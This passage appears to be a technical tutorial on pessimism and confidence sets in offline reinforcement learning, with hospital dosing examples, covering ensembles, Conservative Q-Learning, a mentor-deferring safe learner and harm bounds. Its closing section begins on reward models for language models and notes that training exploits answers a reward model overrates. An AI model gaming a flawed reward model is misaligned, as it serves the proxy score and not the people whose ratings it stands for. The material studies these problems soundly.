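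$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_M\ V(\pi,M)$$

Value-centric pessimism first finds the model under which even the best policy earns the least, and then uses that model's best policy:

$$\hat M=\arg\min_M\ \max_\pi\ V(\pi,M),\qquad \hat\pi=\pi_{\hat M}$$

Analysts use the second method because many popular algorithms estimate only the optimal value function, which gives the value of an action if all later decisions are the best possible. In the multi-step problems so far, each policy had its own confidence set. A set of optimal value functions instead shows how much the best policy would earn under each model, but generally not how much any other policy would.

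Their first example has one situation, two actions and two possible value functions. With a small margin of 0.01, the values are:

| | Action $x$ | Action $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Function 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Worst case | 0.49 | 0 |

Policy-centric pessimism chooses $x$, which loses at most 0.02. Value-centric pessimism compares the best values under the two functions, 1 and 0.51, and treats function 2 as the worst case. It then chooses $y$, which gains 0.02 over $x$ if function 2 is true but loses 1 if function 1 is true.

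A second example adds a safe action:

| | Action $x$ | Action $y$ | Action $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Function 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

Action $z$ loses only 0.01 in either world, so it is the obvious choice. Value-centric pessimism never chooses it, because $z$ is not the best action under either function. Policy-centric pessimism and the regret rule both choose it.

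### A small set with no safe choice

A better rule solves the problem in these examples, but Liu and colleagues also prove that sometimes no rule can, even if the confidence set is small and contains the truth.

We can describe their construction as a course of treatment. The first treatment is $u$ or $v$. One brings an immediate benefit of 0.5 on average and the other $0.5+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. Each leaves the patient with one of very many condition codes, which fall into two hidden groups, A and B. The treatment with the larger immediate benefit always leads to group B. A check-up then reveals the patient's group, and the doctor chooses a final treatment $x$, $y$ or $z$. In the log, the final treatment is always $z$.

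| Final treatment | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | 1 |
| The better of $x$ and $y$ | 1 | 0 |
| The worse of $x$ and $y$ | −2 | −2 |

Nobody can tell from the log whether $x$ or $y$ is better, so the only sensible final treatment is $z$. The first decision therefore matters, because $z$ is worth 1 in group B and 0 in group A. A doctor who picks the first treatment by coin toss loses about 0.5 on average.

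The optimal value function doesn't help with that decision. A doctor who knew $x$ and $y$ perfectly could gain 1 for a patient in either group, so the function's value is 1 for every code. Its values for $u$ and $v$ are almost equal, with one at 1.5 and the other at $1.5+\Delta$. An error of $\Delta$ in these values causes a loss of about 0.5, because they are calculated for a final choice that the doctor can't make.

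The doctor has two ways to find out which treatment leads to group B. Detecting the difference in immediate benefit takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records, or 10,000 when $\Delta=0.01$. The alternative is to find the same code in a record of a first treatment and in a record of a check-up, which takes on the order of $\sqrt S$ records for $S$ codes. In general, bringing the expected loss below $\varepsilon$ requires at least on the order of

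$$\frac1\varepsilon\min\Bigl\{\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Bigr\}$$

records. The function class contains only four functions, it satisfies realizability for the optimal value function and Bellman completeness, and the log covers the optimal policy with a ratio of at most about 2.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee for whole-set pessimism, which assumes that the class contains the value function of every candidate policy. One such policy is "give $u$, then always $z$". Its value function is 0 for codes in group A and 1 for codes in group B, so the class would have to reveal the groups.

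### Separating the decision from the estimate

Liu and colleagues use this result to split the loss into two parts. Their rule chooses a probability distribution $\rho$ over policies that solves

$$\min_{\rho}\ \max_{M}\ \Bigl\{V(\pi_M,M)-\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}\bigl[V(\pi,M)\bigr]-\lambda\max_{f}D(f,M)\Bigr\}$$

Here $M$ ranges over the models whose optimal value function is in the confidence set, and $\pi_M$ is the best policy under $M$. The first two terms are the regret under $M$. The term $D(f,M)$ measures how badly a function $f$ in the set fits model $M$ along the path of $\pi_M$, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the analyst chooses.

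Call the result of this minimisation the decision complexity. If the set contains the true optimal value function, with true model $M^*$, the expected loss is at most

$$\text{decision complexity}+\lambda\max_f D(f,M^*)$$

The last term is the estimation error, weighted by $\lambda$. The maximum over models is at least as large as the expression for $M^*$, and moving the $D$ term to the other side gives the bound.

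In the dose example, if dose 4 cures 80%, it is the best dose, and functions in the set can be wrong about it by up to 0.6, so $D$ can reach $0.6^2=0.36$. If dose 4 cures 20%, dose 2 is best, and all the functions give dose 2 the same value, so $D$ is zero. The penalty therefore lowers the regret from missing a good dose 4 by $0.36\lambda$, but doesn't change the regret from giving a bad one. At $\lambda=0$ the rule is the regret rule and gives dose 4 to half of the patients. At $\lambda=0.5$ the share given dose 4 falls to 20%, and from about $\lambda=0.83$ everyone gets dose 2, as under pessimism.

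The decision is easy in the example with the safe third action, although the functions disagree completely about $x$ and $y$, and hard in the course of treatment with hidden groups, where the values of the first treatments differ by only $\Delta$. An analyst can therefore look for conditions that control each part. A clear gap between the best action and the next best keeps the decision complexity low, and so does a penalty for departing from a given policy. A third condition, on how fast value falls away from the best action, covers continuous choices such as doses.

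For the estimation error, any one of three conditions is enough: Bellman completeness, a class that contains the true density ratio, or a low-rank structure in the Bellman errors together with a special way of collecting the data. Each of these works with any condition for the decision, which gives nine combinations. Earlier work had covered two of them. For problems with a penalty on departures, the analysis also reduces the number of records needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many records instead of sixteen times as many.

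### Discarding actions and choosing what to try

Upper bounds are useful even to a cautious analyst because they can rule out actions. The analyst can discard any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. If the confidence set contains the true value function, this test never discards the best action, because that action's upper bound is at least its true value, which is at least every other action's lower bound.

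With straight lines and the 2,000 records, dose 4's lower bound is above the upper bounds of both logged doses, which rules those two out. Dose 3 remains because its range overlaps dose 4's. Comparing doses under one function at a time is stricter than comparing their bounds, and it leaves only dose 4. Every line in the set rises by at least 0.043 per unit of dose, so dose 4 has a higher value than dose 3 under all of them.

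If instead dose 4 cures between 20% and 80% of patients, the hospital can't tell whether it is better than dose 2 and may want a trial. Giving dose 4 to 100 patients would lead to at most 30 fewer recoveries, on average, than giving them dose 2. The trial would measure dose 4's recovery rate to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to choose between the doses if the true rate is near 20% or 80%. If the rate is 80%, a hospital that expects 10,000 later patients could gain 3,000 recoveries by switching to dose 4. Optimism is appropriate when choosing which dose to try, because the dose with the highest upper bound has the largest possible gain.

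Jiang and Xie point out that such experiments are harmless in a simulator but can have serious consequences for real patients, especially early on, when the learner knows little. The calculation above also gives equal weight to a recovery lost now and one gained later, which the first 100 patients may not accept.

Foster and colleagues turned both uses of the upper bound into learning rules for one-step decisions. The elimination rule discards every action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound and picks at random among the rest. The optimistic rule picks the action with the highest upper bound. Both rules refit the confidence set periodically as records accumulate.

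The total regret of the elimination rule over $T$ decisions is at most on the order of $\sqrt{T L\ln N}$ for a class of $N$ functions, up to logarithmic factors. The constant $L$ is small if a function that fits well on the best actions must also fit well everywhere else. The elimination rule works well under this condition because the best action always has a fair chance of being chosen, so records of that action keep accumulating. The optimistic rule may choose the best action too rarely, and its guarantee requires an initial period of random choices.

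Both rules can fail badly. In an example from Foster and colleagues, each of $N$ situations has a good action that pays slightly less than 1 and a bad action that pays 0. The class contains the true function and $N$ others, each wrong in just one situation, where it gives the good action 0 and the bad action 1. Records from other situations can't exclude such a function. When a situation first occurs, the bad action therefore has the higher upper bound, and the optimistic rule picks it. The elimination rule can't discard either action and picks the bad one half the time.

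With 10,000 situations and 10,000 patients, about 6,300 situations occur at least once, and the optimistic rule makes a mistake in each. A slower method that tracks every function separately would have regret on the order of $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$ for $K$ actions, or about 430 here, ignoring constants.

Such cases didn't appear in their experiments, which used 18 data sets: two of web-search rankings, eight of classification problems, and eight noisy versions of those classification problems. The learner saw only the reward of the action it chose. The comparison methods were occasionally choosing an action at random, searching over policies directly, and bootstrapping.

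With boosted regression trees, both rules did better overall than the first two methods. Bootstrapping sometimes beat them, mostly on the noisy data sets, but did poorly on some of the others. On a scale where the best method on each data set scores 0 and the worst scores 1, the two rules almost always scored below 0.2. Elimination did slightly better than optimism overall. On a letter-recognition task, bootstrapping earned low rewards and produced narrow ranges that hardly shrank, which suggests that the ranges didn't contain the true values. The other methods had one advantage in the comparison. Foster and colleagues reported the best tuning for those methods at each sample size, but a single tuning for their own.

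### Asking when the range is wide

A hospital that can't choose between two doses may be able to refer the patient to a specialist. The simplest rule is to give dose 4 if its lower bound is above 0.5, give dose 2 if dose 4's upper bound is below 0.5, and refer the patient otherwise.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyse an idealised learner that can always hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The learner starts with a prior probability for each of a countable set of world models and updates these probabilities as it observes results. At every step it does the following:

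1. It collects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to more than $\beta$, for example 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among these models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and computes what the mentor would earn.
4. It hands over the decision if this exceeds the worst-case value from step 2 by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero.

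Suppose the learner can secure 0.5 with dose 2, and the draw implies that the mentor would earn 0.7 with dose 4. If the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the learner asks the mentor with probability (0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 10%.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the learner does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The learner can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails by coin toss, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, the learner ends up choosing heads more than half the time, for any $\beta$.

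Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For an event $E$ of limited computational complexity, the probability that the learner ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world model $\mu$. The proof imagines a second model that matches the truth until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation made before $E$ can distinguish the two, so the second model's probability remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second model stays in the set, and any policy that would cause $E$ at once has a worst-case value of zero. The learner then either avoids $E$ or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe the event in advance.

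The required caution can be extreme. If the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.1, keeping the risk below 1% requires $\beta=0.99999$, and the analyst doesn't know the true model's prior probability or $c_E$. The result assumes that the true world is among the models, and it offers no protection if the mentor causes the event. The performance guarantees hold only in the long run, and the method is computationally intractable except for very simple classes of models.

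*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a similar argument to bound the probability that a single action causes harm. Suppose there are many theories of the world, one of them is true, and each theory $i$ implies a probability $h_i$ that the action is harmful. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of harm is at all times at most

$$\max_i\ \frac{P(i\mid\text{data})\,h_i}{\delta\,P(i^*)}$$

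where $P(i\mid\text{data})$ is the current probability of theory $i$ and $P(i^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory. The bound holds because the true theory's probability rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$.

This bound can be very loose. With $\delta=0.05$ and a prior of 0.01 for the true theory, the denominator is 0.0005. If the risk of harm is one in 10,000 under a theory with a current probability of 90%, the bound is already 18%. The same source shows that the analyst can instead keep a set of theories whose plausibility exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is below $\delta P(i^*)$, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. The highest risk under any theory in the set is then a valid upper bound, and the hospital could refer every treatment whose bound exceeds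 some limit.

The threshold again depends on the unknown prior of the true theory. A low threshold is safer, but it admits more theories, and a single alarming theory is enough to trigger a referral. Referrals become rarer only if they produce new information. Cohen and Hutter's learner asks its mentor for help less and less often because it sees the results of the mentor's choices. If the specialist always gives dose 2 as well, the range for dose 4 stays as wide, and the hospital will have the same reason to refer the next patient.

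## Approximating the range with neural networks

Every rule in the last section requires the lowest and highest predictions in the confidence set. A formula gives these for lines and other linear classes. But if the hospital trains a neural network with a million adjustable weights to predict recovery from the dose and each patient's full medical history, it can no longer compute the exact set.

As we saw earlier, the search for the bounds is unreliable for such networks. The radius is also a problem. A network with far more weights than there are patients can usually memorise all 2,000 outcomes, so the smallest error in the class is 0, while the true recovery rates have a mean squared error of about 0.245. The set therefore contains the truth only if the radius is at least about 0.245, but a radius of 0.25 also admits a network that predicts 50% for every patient at every dose.

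In practice, analysts train one or more networks in the usual way and use them in place of the set.

### Equal test scores, different predictions

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on new data from the same source. These predictors form a confidence set with no stated radius.

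D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a simulated epidemic. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a daily rate of $b - 1/m$, where $b$ is the transmission rate and $m$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 5 infectious days gives growth of 10% a day, and so does a rate of 0.15 with 20 days. Early case counts can't distinguish the two, but under the standard equations, 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. They found pairs of $b$ and $m$ whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart, and which pair their fitting procedure returned depended on where it started searching.

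They then trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The table gives the average accuracy and how much it varied between copies.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
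| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on the altered ones well. Two copies typically gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the photographs of objects in unusual settings.

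The same thing happened with ten networks that diagnose eye disease from retinal images. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four camera types in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed for a fifth type.

Retraining with new random seeds finds only some of the functions that fit the log, which is why D'Amour and colleagues describe it as a conservative test. If the networks disagree about dose 4, the hospital knows that the log doesn't determine that dose's value, but if they agree, other networks that fit equally well may still disagree.

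### What the spread of an ensemble measures

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. To estimate an action's value cautiously, an analyst takes the lowest prediction in the group, or the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

The one-bend curves show where the spread comes from. Training adjusts only the weights that affect predictions for logged records. The bend $c$ has no effect at doses 1 and 2, so it keeps its random starting value while the other weights move until the curve passes through 0.40 and 0.50. The trained curves agree at both logged doses, but if the starting values of $c$ have a standard deviation of 0.02, their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.04 at dose 3 and 0.12 at dose 4.

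The spread is larger for doses further from those in the log, as it should be, but its size depends on the starting values the analyst chose. With a standard deviation of 0.002 for $c$, the spread at dose 4 is 0.012, and the hospital might conclude it knows dose 4's value well. An ensemble of straight lines has no spread, because training moves every line to the same least-squares fit. It also doesn't reflect the sampling noise, since all its members fit the same 2,000 outcomes.

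An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested how far the minimum alone could take a learner. They started from soft actor-critic, a standard method that alternates between estimating a policy's value and improving the policy, and replaced its two value networks with $N$. They called the result SAC-N. If the networks' predictions for an action follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their minimum is on average about

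$$m - k_N\,\sigma$$

where $k_N$ is 0.6 for 2 networks, 1.5 for 10, 2.2 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. Adding networks therefore increases the penalty, but more and more slowly.

Their tests used D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. On a log from a running robot, the gap between the networks' average and minimum was much larger for random actions than for logged ones, so the spread did respond to missing coverage. But on logs from a one-legged hopping robot, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks to do well. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that the method often needs a large ensemble to be stable.

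An and colleagues traced this to the networks' slopes. Suppose an action consists of a morning dose and an evening dose, and all the networks agree on the value of the logged combination. If they have different slopes for the morning dose but the same slope for the evening dose, they will disagree when a policy changes the morning dose and agree when it changes the evening dose, although the log supports neither change. For a small step $k$ in direction $w$, the variance of the predictions is about

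$$k^2\,w^\top\,\mathrm{Var}(\nabla_a f_i)\,w$$

where $\nabla_a f_i$ is the slope of network $i$ with respect to the action. If the networks' slopes hardly differ in some direction, a policy can move that way with almost no penalty.

EDAC adds a term to the training loss that penalises pairs of networks for having similar slopes at logged actions. With this term, fewer than 50 networks were enough for the hopping robot. Over 18 data sets, EDAC averaged 85.2 and SAC-N 84.5. The difference was much larger on a small log of human demonstrations with a robot hand and a pen, where EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-N 9.5. But the analyst sets the weight of the new term, so the spread partly reflects that choice and can't be used to measure how much uncertainty the log leaves about the values.

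### How shared targets can turn a penalty into a bonus

Over several weeks, each network learns from targets that include the value of the next state. Many methods, including SAC-N and EDAC, compute one cautious target from the whole ensemble and train every network towards it. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that sharing a target in this way can make the final estimate too high.

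Suppose an ensemble has two members, both straight lines, and there is no discounting and no immediate reward for the first week's dose. The two members assign values of 0.30 and 0.50 to a patient's state after dose 1 (mean 0.40, standard deviation 0.10). Both assign 0.50 to the state after dose 2.

With a shared target of the average minus one standard deviation, both members learn a value of 0.30 for dose 1 and 0.50 for dose 2. A line through these points predicts $3(0.50) - 2(0.30) = 0.90$ at dose 4. Both members make this prediction, so the final lower bound is also 0.90, which is higher than the estimate of 0.70 without any pessimism.

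If each member instead learns from its own values, one predicts 0.90 at dose 4 and the other $3(0.50) - 2(0.50) = 0.50$. Their average is 0.70 and their standard deviation is 0.20, so the lower bound is 0.50.

Lowering a target at dose 1 raises the line at dose 4, and the shared target hides the disagreement that should have warned about this. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove a general version for extremely wide networks. Let the vector $u$ contain the differences between networks that remain from their random starts, and let the matrix $B$ describe how training carries these differences back from later steps to earlier ones. After many rounds of training, the amounts subtracted from the average are

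$$\text{own targets: } \sqrt{\mathbb E[(Bu)^2]}\qquad\qquad \text{shared targets: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb E[u^2]}$$

with squares and roots applied to each entry. The first expression is a standard deviation and can't be negative. The second can be, because $B$ may have negative entries, like the $-2$ that multiplies dose 1 in the line's prediction for dose 4. In 221 of 1,000 simulations with linear models and random data, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one action.

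Separate targets therefore keep the estimate at or below the ensemble's average, but the estimate can still exceed the true value if the average itself is too high.

The difference between separate and shared targets mattered most in tasks where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze using a log of runs between other places. With 64 networks and separate targets, the method scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two data sets from the largest maze, while the best earlier scores in the comparison were 39.6 and 47.5. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely on the harder mazes, although the code differed by only two lines. On simpler walking and running tasks, taking a shared minimum over 4 networks worked as well as separate targets, but with 64 networks it did much worse on 7 of 12 data sets. The good results for SAC-N and EDAC show that shared targets don't always cause this failure.

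The best settings for the maze tasks subtracted four or eight standard deviations. Even four would be extremely cautious if the spread were a standard error, so the spread probably understated the real uncertainty. When the log contained only expert behaviour, the networks had no examples of bad actions to learn from, and Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a term that directly lowered the values of actions the policy preferred to the logged ones. Training with 64 separate networks took about nine times as long as with one, and ensembles that share most of their weights, which need less computation, were unreliable in the mazes.

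### Conservative Q-Learning

The term that Ghasemipour and colleagues added comes from a method that needs no ensemble. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a value function $f$ for a policy $\pi$ by repeatedly minimising

$$\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb E_{s\sim\text{log},\,a\sim\pi}[f(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\text{log}}[f(s,a)]\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\bigl[(f(s,a)-y)^2\bigr]$$

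where $y$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the previous version of $f$. The last term is the usual squared error. The first lowers the values of actions the policy would take, and the second raises the values of actions in the log. The weight $\alpha$ controls the size of both effects.

In a table with one entry per situation and action, we can solve this exactly. For a one-step decision, setting the derivative to zero gives

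$$f(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where $\bar r(s,a)$ is the average logged reward and $\pi_0$ is the logging policy. Take "always dose 2" with $\alpha=0.04$. Dose 2 has a logging probability of 0.5, so its value falls from 0.50 to 0.46. The policy never gives dose 1, so that dose's value rises from 0.40 to 0.44.

The result is a lower bound on the policy's value, but not on the value of every action. If the analyst leaves out the term that raises the values of logged actions, the values become 0.40 for dose 1 and 0.42 for dose 2, and no dose has a value above its logged average. This version is more pessimistic about the policy than necessary.

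For decisions over several steps, Kumar and colleagues prove that the penalties add up along the policy's path, and that the result is a lower bound with high probability if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. With no sampling error, any positive $\alpha$ is enough. The required $\alpha$ grows as the policy approaches the logging policy, because the average penalty shrinks toward zero.

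The proof excludes dose 4. Its logging probability is zero, so no squared error limits its value, and the first term pushes it down indefinitely. In a neural network, lowering the value of one action also changes the values of others, so the final value of dose 4 depends on the network and the length of training.

Conservative Q-Learning therefore treats untried actions differently than the confidence set does. If the hospital knew the dose curve was a straight line, it would choose dose 4 using the confidence set. The penalty in Conservative Q-Learning depends only on how rarely an action appears in the log, so it would lower dose 4's estimated value even then. An and colleagues object to this, arguing that a learner should be free to choose an untried action if it can predict the action's value confidently.

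Kumar and colleagues also compared estimated policy values with the returns the policies actually earned. The table gives the estimate minus the actual return for three logs from the hopping robot, so the number is negative when the estimate is a valid lower bound.

| Log | Conservative Q-Learning | Without the term that raises logged actions | Minimum of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert policies | −43 | −151 | 24,050 |
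| Mixed policies | −11 | −23 | 2,470 |
| Medium policy | −7 | −157 | 885,000 |

The minimum of 20 networks was far from a lower bound. This fits An and colleagues' later finding that these tasks need hundreds of networks. But a policy can score well even if its estimated value is wrong, so An and colleagues' high scores don't show that the minimum of 500 networks is a valid bound. Conservative Q-Learning passed on all three logs, though its proofs cover only tables, linear classes and idealised networks. In 2026, Liu and colleagues gave the first analysis of how many records it needs with general function classes.

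### Adjusting caution to each state

Conservative Q-Learning uses the same $\alpha$ in every state, even if the log covers some states much better than others. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) tries to vary the caution from state to state. It builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates an action outside the log. IQL gives each state a value between the average and the best of its logged actions, and raising the setting $\tau$ moves that value closer to the best. If half the patients got a dose worth 0.40 and the other half got one worth 0.50, $\tau=0.5$ gives 0.45 and $\tau=0.9$ gives 0.49.

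UNIQ lowers $\tau$ where its networks disagree:

1. Set aside 20% of the log.
2. Train a small ensemble of value functions on the rest, and measure the standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ of their predictions in each state.
3. For each record set aside, compute the gap between the average value of the state and the reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Find the number $\hat q$ that a chosen share of the gaps, such as 90%, do not exceed.
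4. Divide $\sigma(s)$ by $\hat q$. If the result is well below 1, use a $\tau$ near the top of its range. If it is well above 1, use one near the bottom.

The method also subtracts $\kappa$ times the standard deviation from the training targets. Step 3 is a form of conformal prediction. It uses errors on separate records to find a threshold that a new error from the same source will exceed only with a chosen probability.

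This guarantee covers the gaps between predicted values and their targets, not the errors in the predicted values. In the two-week example, the true value of the first dose is 0.45 but each patient's target is either 0.81 or 0.09, so even a perfect value function has a gap of 0.36 for every patient. Upadhyay describes $\hat q$ as a single scale factor that makes the spread comparable between tasks, and does not claim a guarantee for each state.

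On nine D4RL data sets, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three runs. It beat IQL's published score on all nine, by an average of 3.6 points. EDAC's published average was higher, at 92.9, but Upadhyay estimates that it needs about ten times as much memory.

Upadhyay then removed parts of the method, using a single run on each of four data sets.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.4 |
| Fixed $\tau$ | 49.1 |
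| No division by $\hat q$ | 45.2 |
| One network instead of an ensemble | 59.1 |

The last row is a problem for the explanation, because a single network did almost as well as the full method even though it has no spread and its caution therefore can't vary with the uncertainty. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the main results. On one hopping-robot log, the full method scored 59.3 in this test but averaged 101.6 over three runs in the main comparison, one of them with the same random seed. If the set-ups were identical, the other two runs would need to have averaged about 123, far above any hopping-robot score in the comparison. UNIQ may well be an improvement on IQL, but these tests don't show that its uncertainty estimate is the reason.

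### Averaging over models instead of fearing the worst

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, drop the penalty altogether. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of how states change and rewards arise. It treats them as equally probable and looks for the policy with the highest average value:

$$\max_\pi\ \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}V(\pi,M_i)$$

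This approximates a Bayesian calculation by using the ensemble in place of the probability distribution over possible worlds. The policy can use everything it has observed since it started, so it can adjust its later actions if one turns out badly.

Suppose dose 4 cures either 20% or 80% of patients, and the hospital considers both equally likely. For a single patient, dose 4's average value is 0.50, the same as dose 2's. But with 100 patients, the hospital can give dose 4 to the first ten and then continue with whichever dose looks better. Ignoring the small chance of picking the wrong dose, the hospital cures about 80 patients if dose 4 is good and 47 if it is bad. That is 63.5 on average, compared with 50 if it always gives dose 2.

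Ni and colleagues ran a similar test with two options and 100 rounds. The log contained only the first option, which gave a reward half the time. The ensemble's members disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second option as about the first, so a learner that penalized disagreement heavily enough always chose the first. The averaging learner tried the second option and kept it if it was better. It lost slightly when the second option was worse and gained a lot when it was better.

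For longer tasks, removing the penalty brings back the problem of overestimated values. NEUBAY deals with this by simulating many steps ahead before it relies on an estimated value. With $H$ simulated steps, the target is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H f(s_H,a_H)$$

where $\hat r_{j+1}$ is a reward predicted by the model. An error in $f$ affects the target only after multiplication by $\gamma^H$. With a discount of 0.99, that factor is 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 256.

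Errors in the model can accumulate over many steps, so NEUBAY stops a simulation when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the logged data. Most simulations could still run for dozens or hundreds of steps. When Ni and colleagues stopped them earlier, by lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of the differences across logged actions, the average score on 12 walking and running data sets fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because the learner overestimated values.

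The stopping rule uses disagreement between models as a sign of error, and Ni and colleagues report that disagreement correlates with the models' prediction errors. This supports using disagreement to decide when to stop trusting a model, but it is weaker evidence about the value of a policy, because small errors can add up over many steps or cancel out. Models can also share an error without disagreeing. A direct test would compare the spread of the value estimates with their actual errors for each action.

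### Is heavy pessimism worth its cost?

Ni and colleagues' main argument against heavy pessimism is that it makes a learner ignore good actions that are rare in the log. To test this, they added a penalty for disagreement to NEUBAY and varied its weight. The second group of data sets comes from NeoRL, a collection with narrower coverage.

| Penalty weight | 12 D4RL data sets | 9 NeoRL data sets |
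|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Heavy penalties clearly lowered scores on average, but Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, which put the penalised versions at a disadvantage. The effect also varied widely. On one log from the hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

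The results across data sets partly support both sides. NEUBAY was one of the best methods on 5 of 11 logs from poor policies, 5 of 7 logs from better policies with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 logs with narrow coverage. It did especially badly in the robot mazes, averaging 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that also learns a model.

The older methods' published scores are now mostly of historical interest. On the 12 D4RL data sets, Ni and colleagues list an average of 61.6 for Conservative Q-Learning and 76.0 for EDAC. The highest average in their comparison is 83.6, from VIPO, a 2025 method that combines a learned model with pessimism. Averaging over models can thus compete with pessimism on these tasks but hasn't replaced it.

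Another, more basic reply to the case against pessimism is that the averaging learner did well in the two-option test because it could try the unknown option and see what happened. A hospital that must choose one dose for everyone and can't revise the choice gets no such benefit. The average also depends on how probable each model is, and the log can't determine this for a dose nobody has taken. In the one-bend example, the average prediction for dose 4 is 0.70 if the starting values of $c$ are centred on zero and 0.40 if they are centred on −0.05, even though both ensembles fit the log equally well.

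Neither approach has solved the problem of choosing its settings offline. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set by running the resulting policies in the real simulator. They note that this is common practice for the methods they compare against. For the hospital, tuning this way would mean testing each candidate policy on patients.

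## Confidence sets for the reward models of language models

Suppose the hospital wants a language model to answer patients' questions. The model can write many answers to each question, and people can't read them all during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer.

Answering a prompt can be treated as a one-step decision problem in which the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action. The logged data are comparisons in which a person picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. The logging policy is whichever model wrote those answers, and the reward model is the learned value function. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) used this correspondence to apply pessimism to language models.

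### What comparisons reveal

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ for prompt $x$:

$$P(a\text{ beats }b\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The usual estimate is the maximum-likelihood reward function, the one under which the recorded choices are most probable.

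The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so even unlimited comparisons can't determine the level of the rewards. This is harmless when we choose between answers to the same prompt. A bigger problem arises if people compared A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D. The comparisons then don't determine the difference between the rewards of A and C either, unless the function class links the rewards of the two pairs.

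Large differences in reward between two answers are hard to measure. At a difference of 5, the better answer wins 99.3% of the time, and measuring the difference to a given precision takes about 38 times as many comparisons as it would for two answers with equal rewards.

### Why training finds the errors

Once developers have a reward model, they train the language model to write answers with a high predicted reward. The optimizer's curse applies here too, and there are a vast number of answers that the reward model might overrate.

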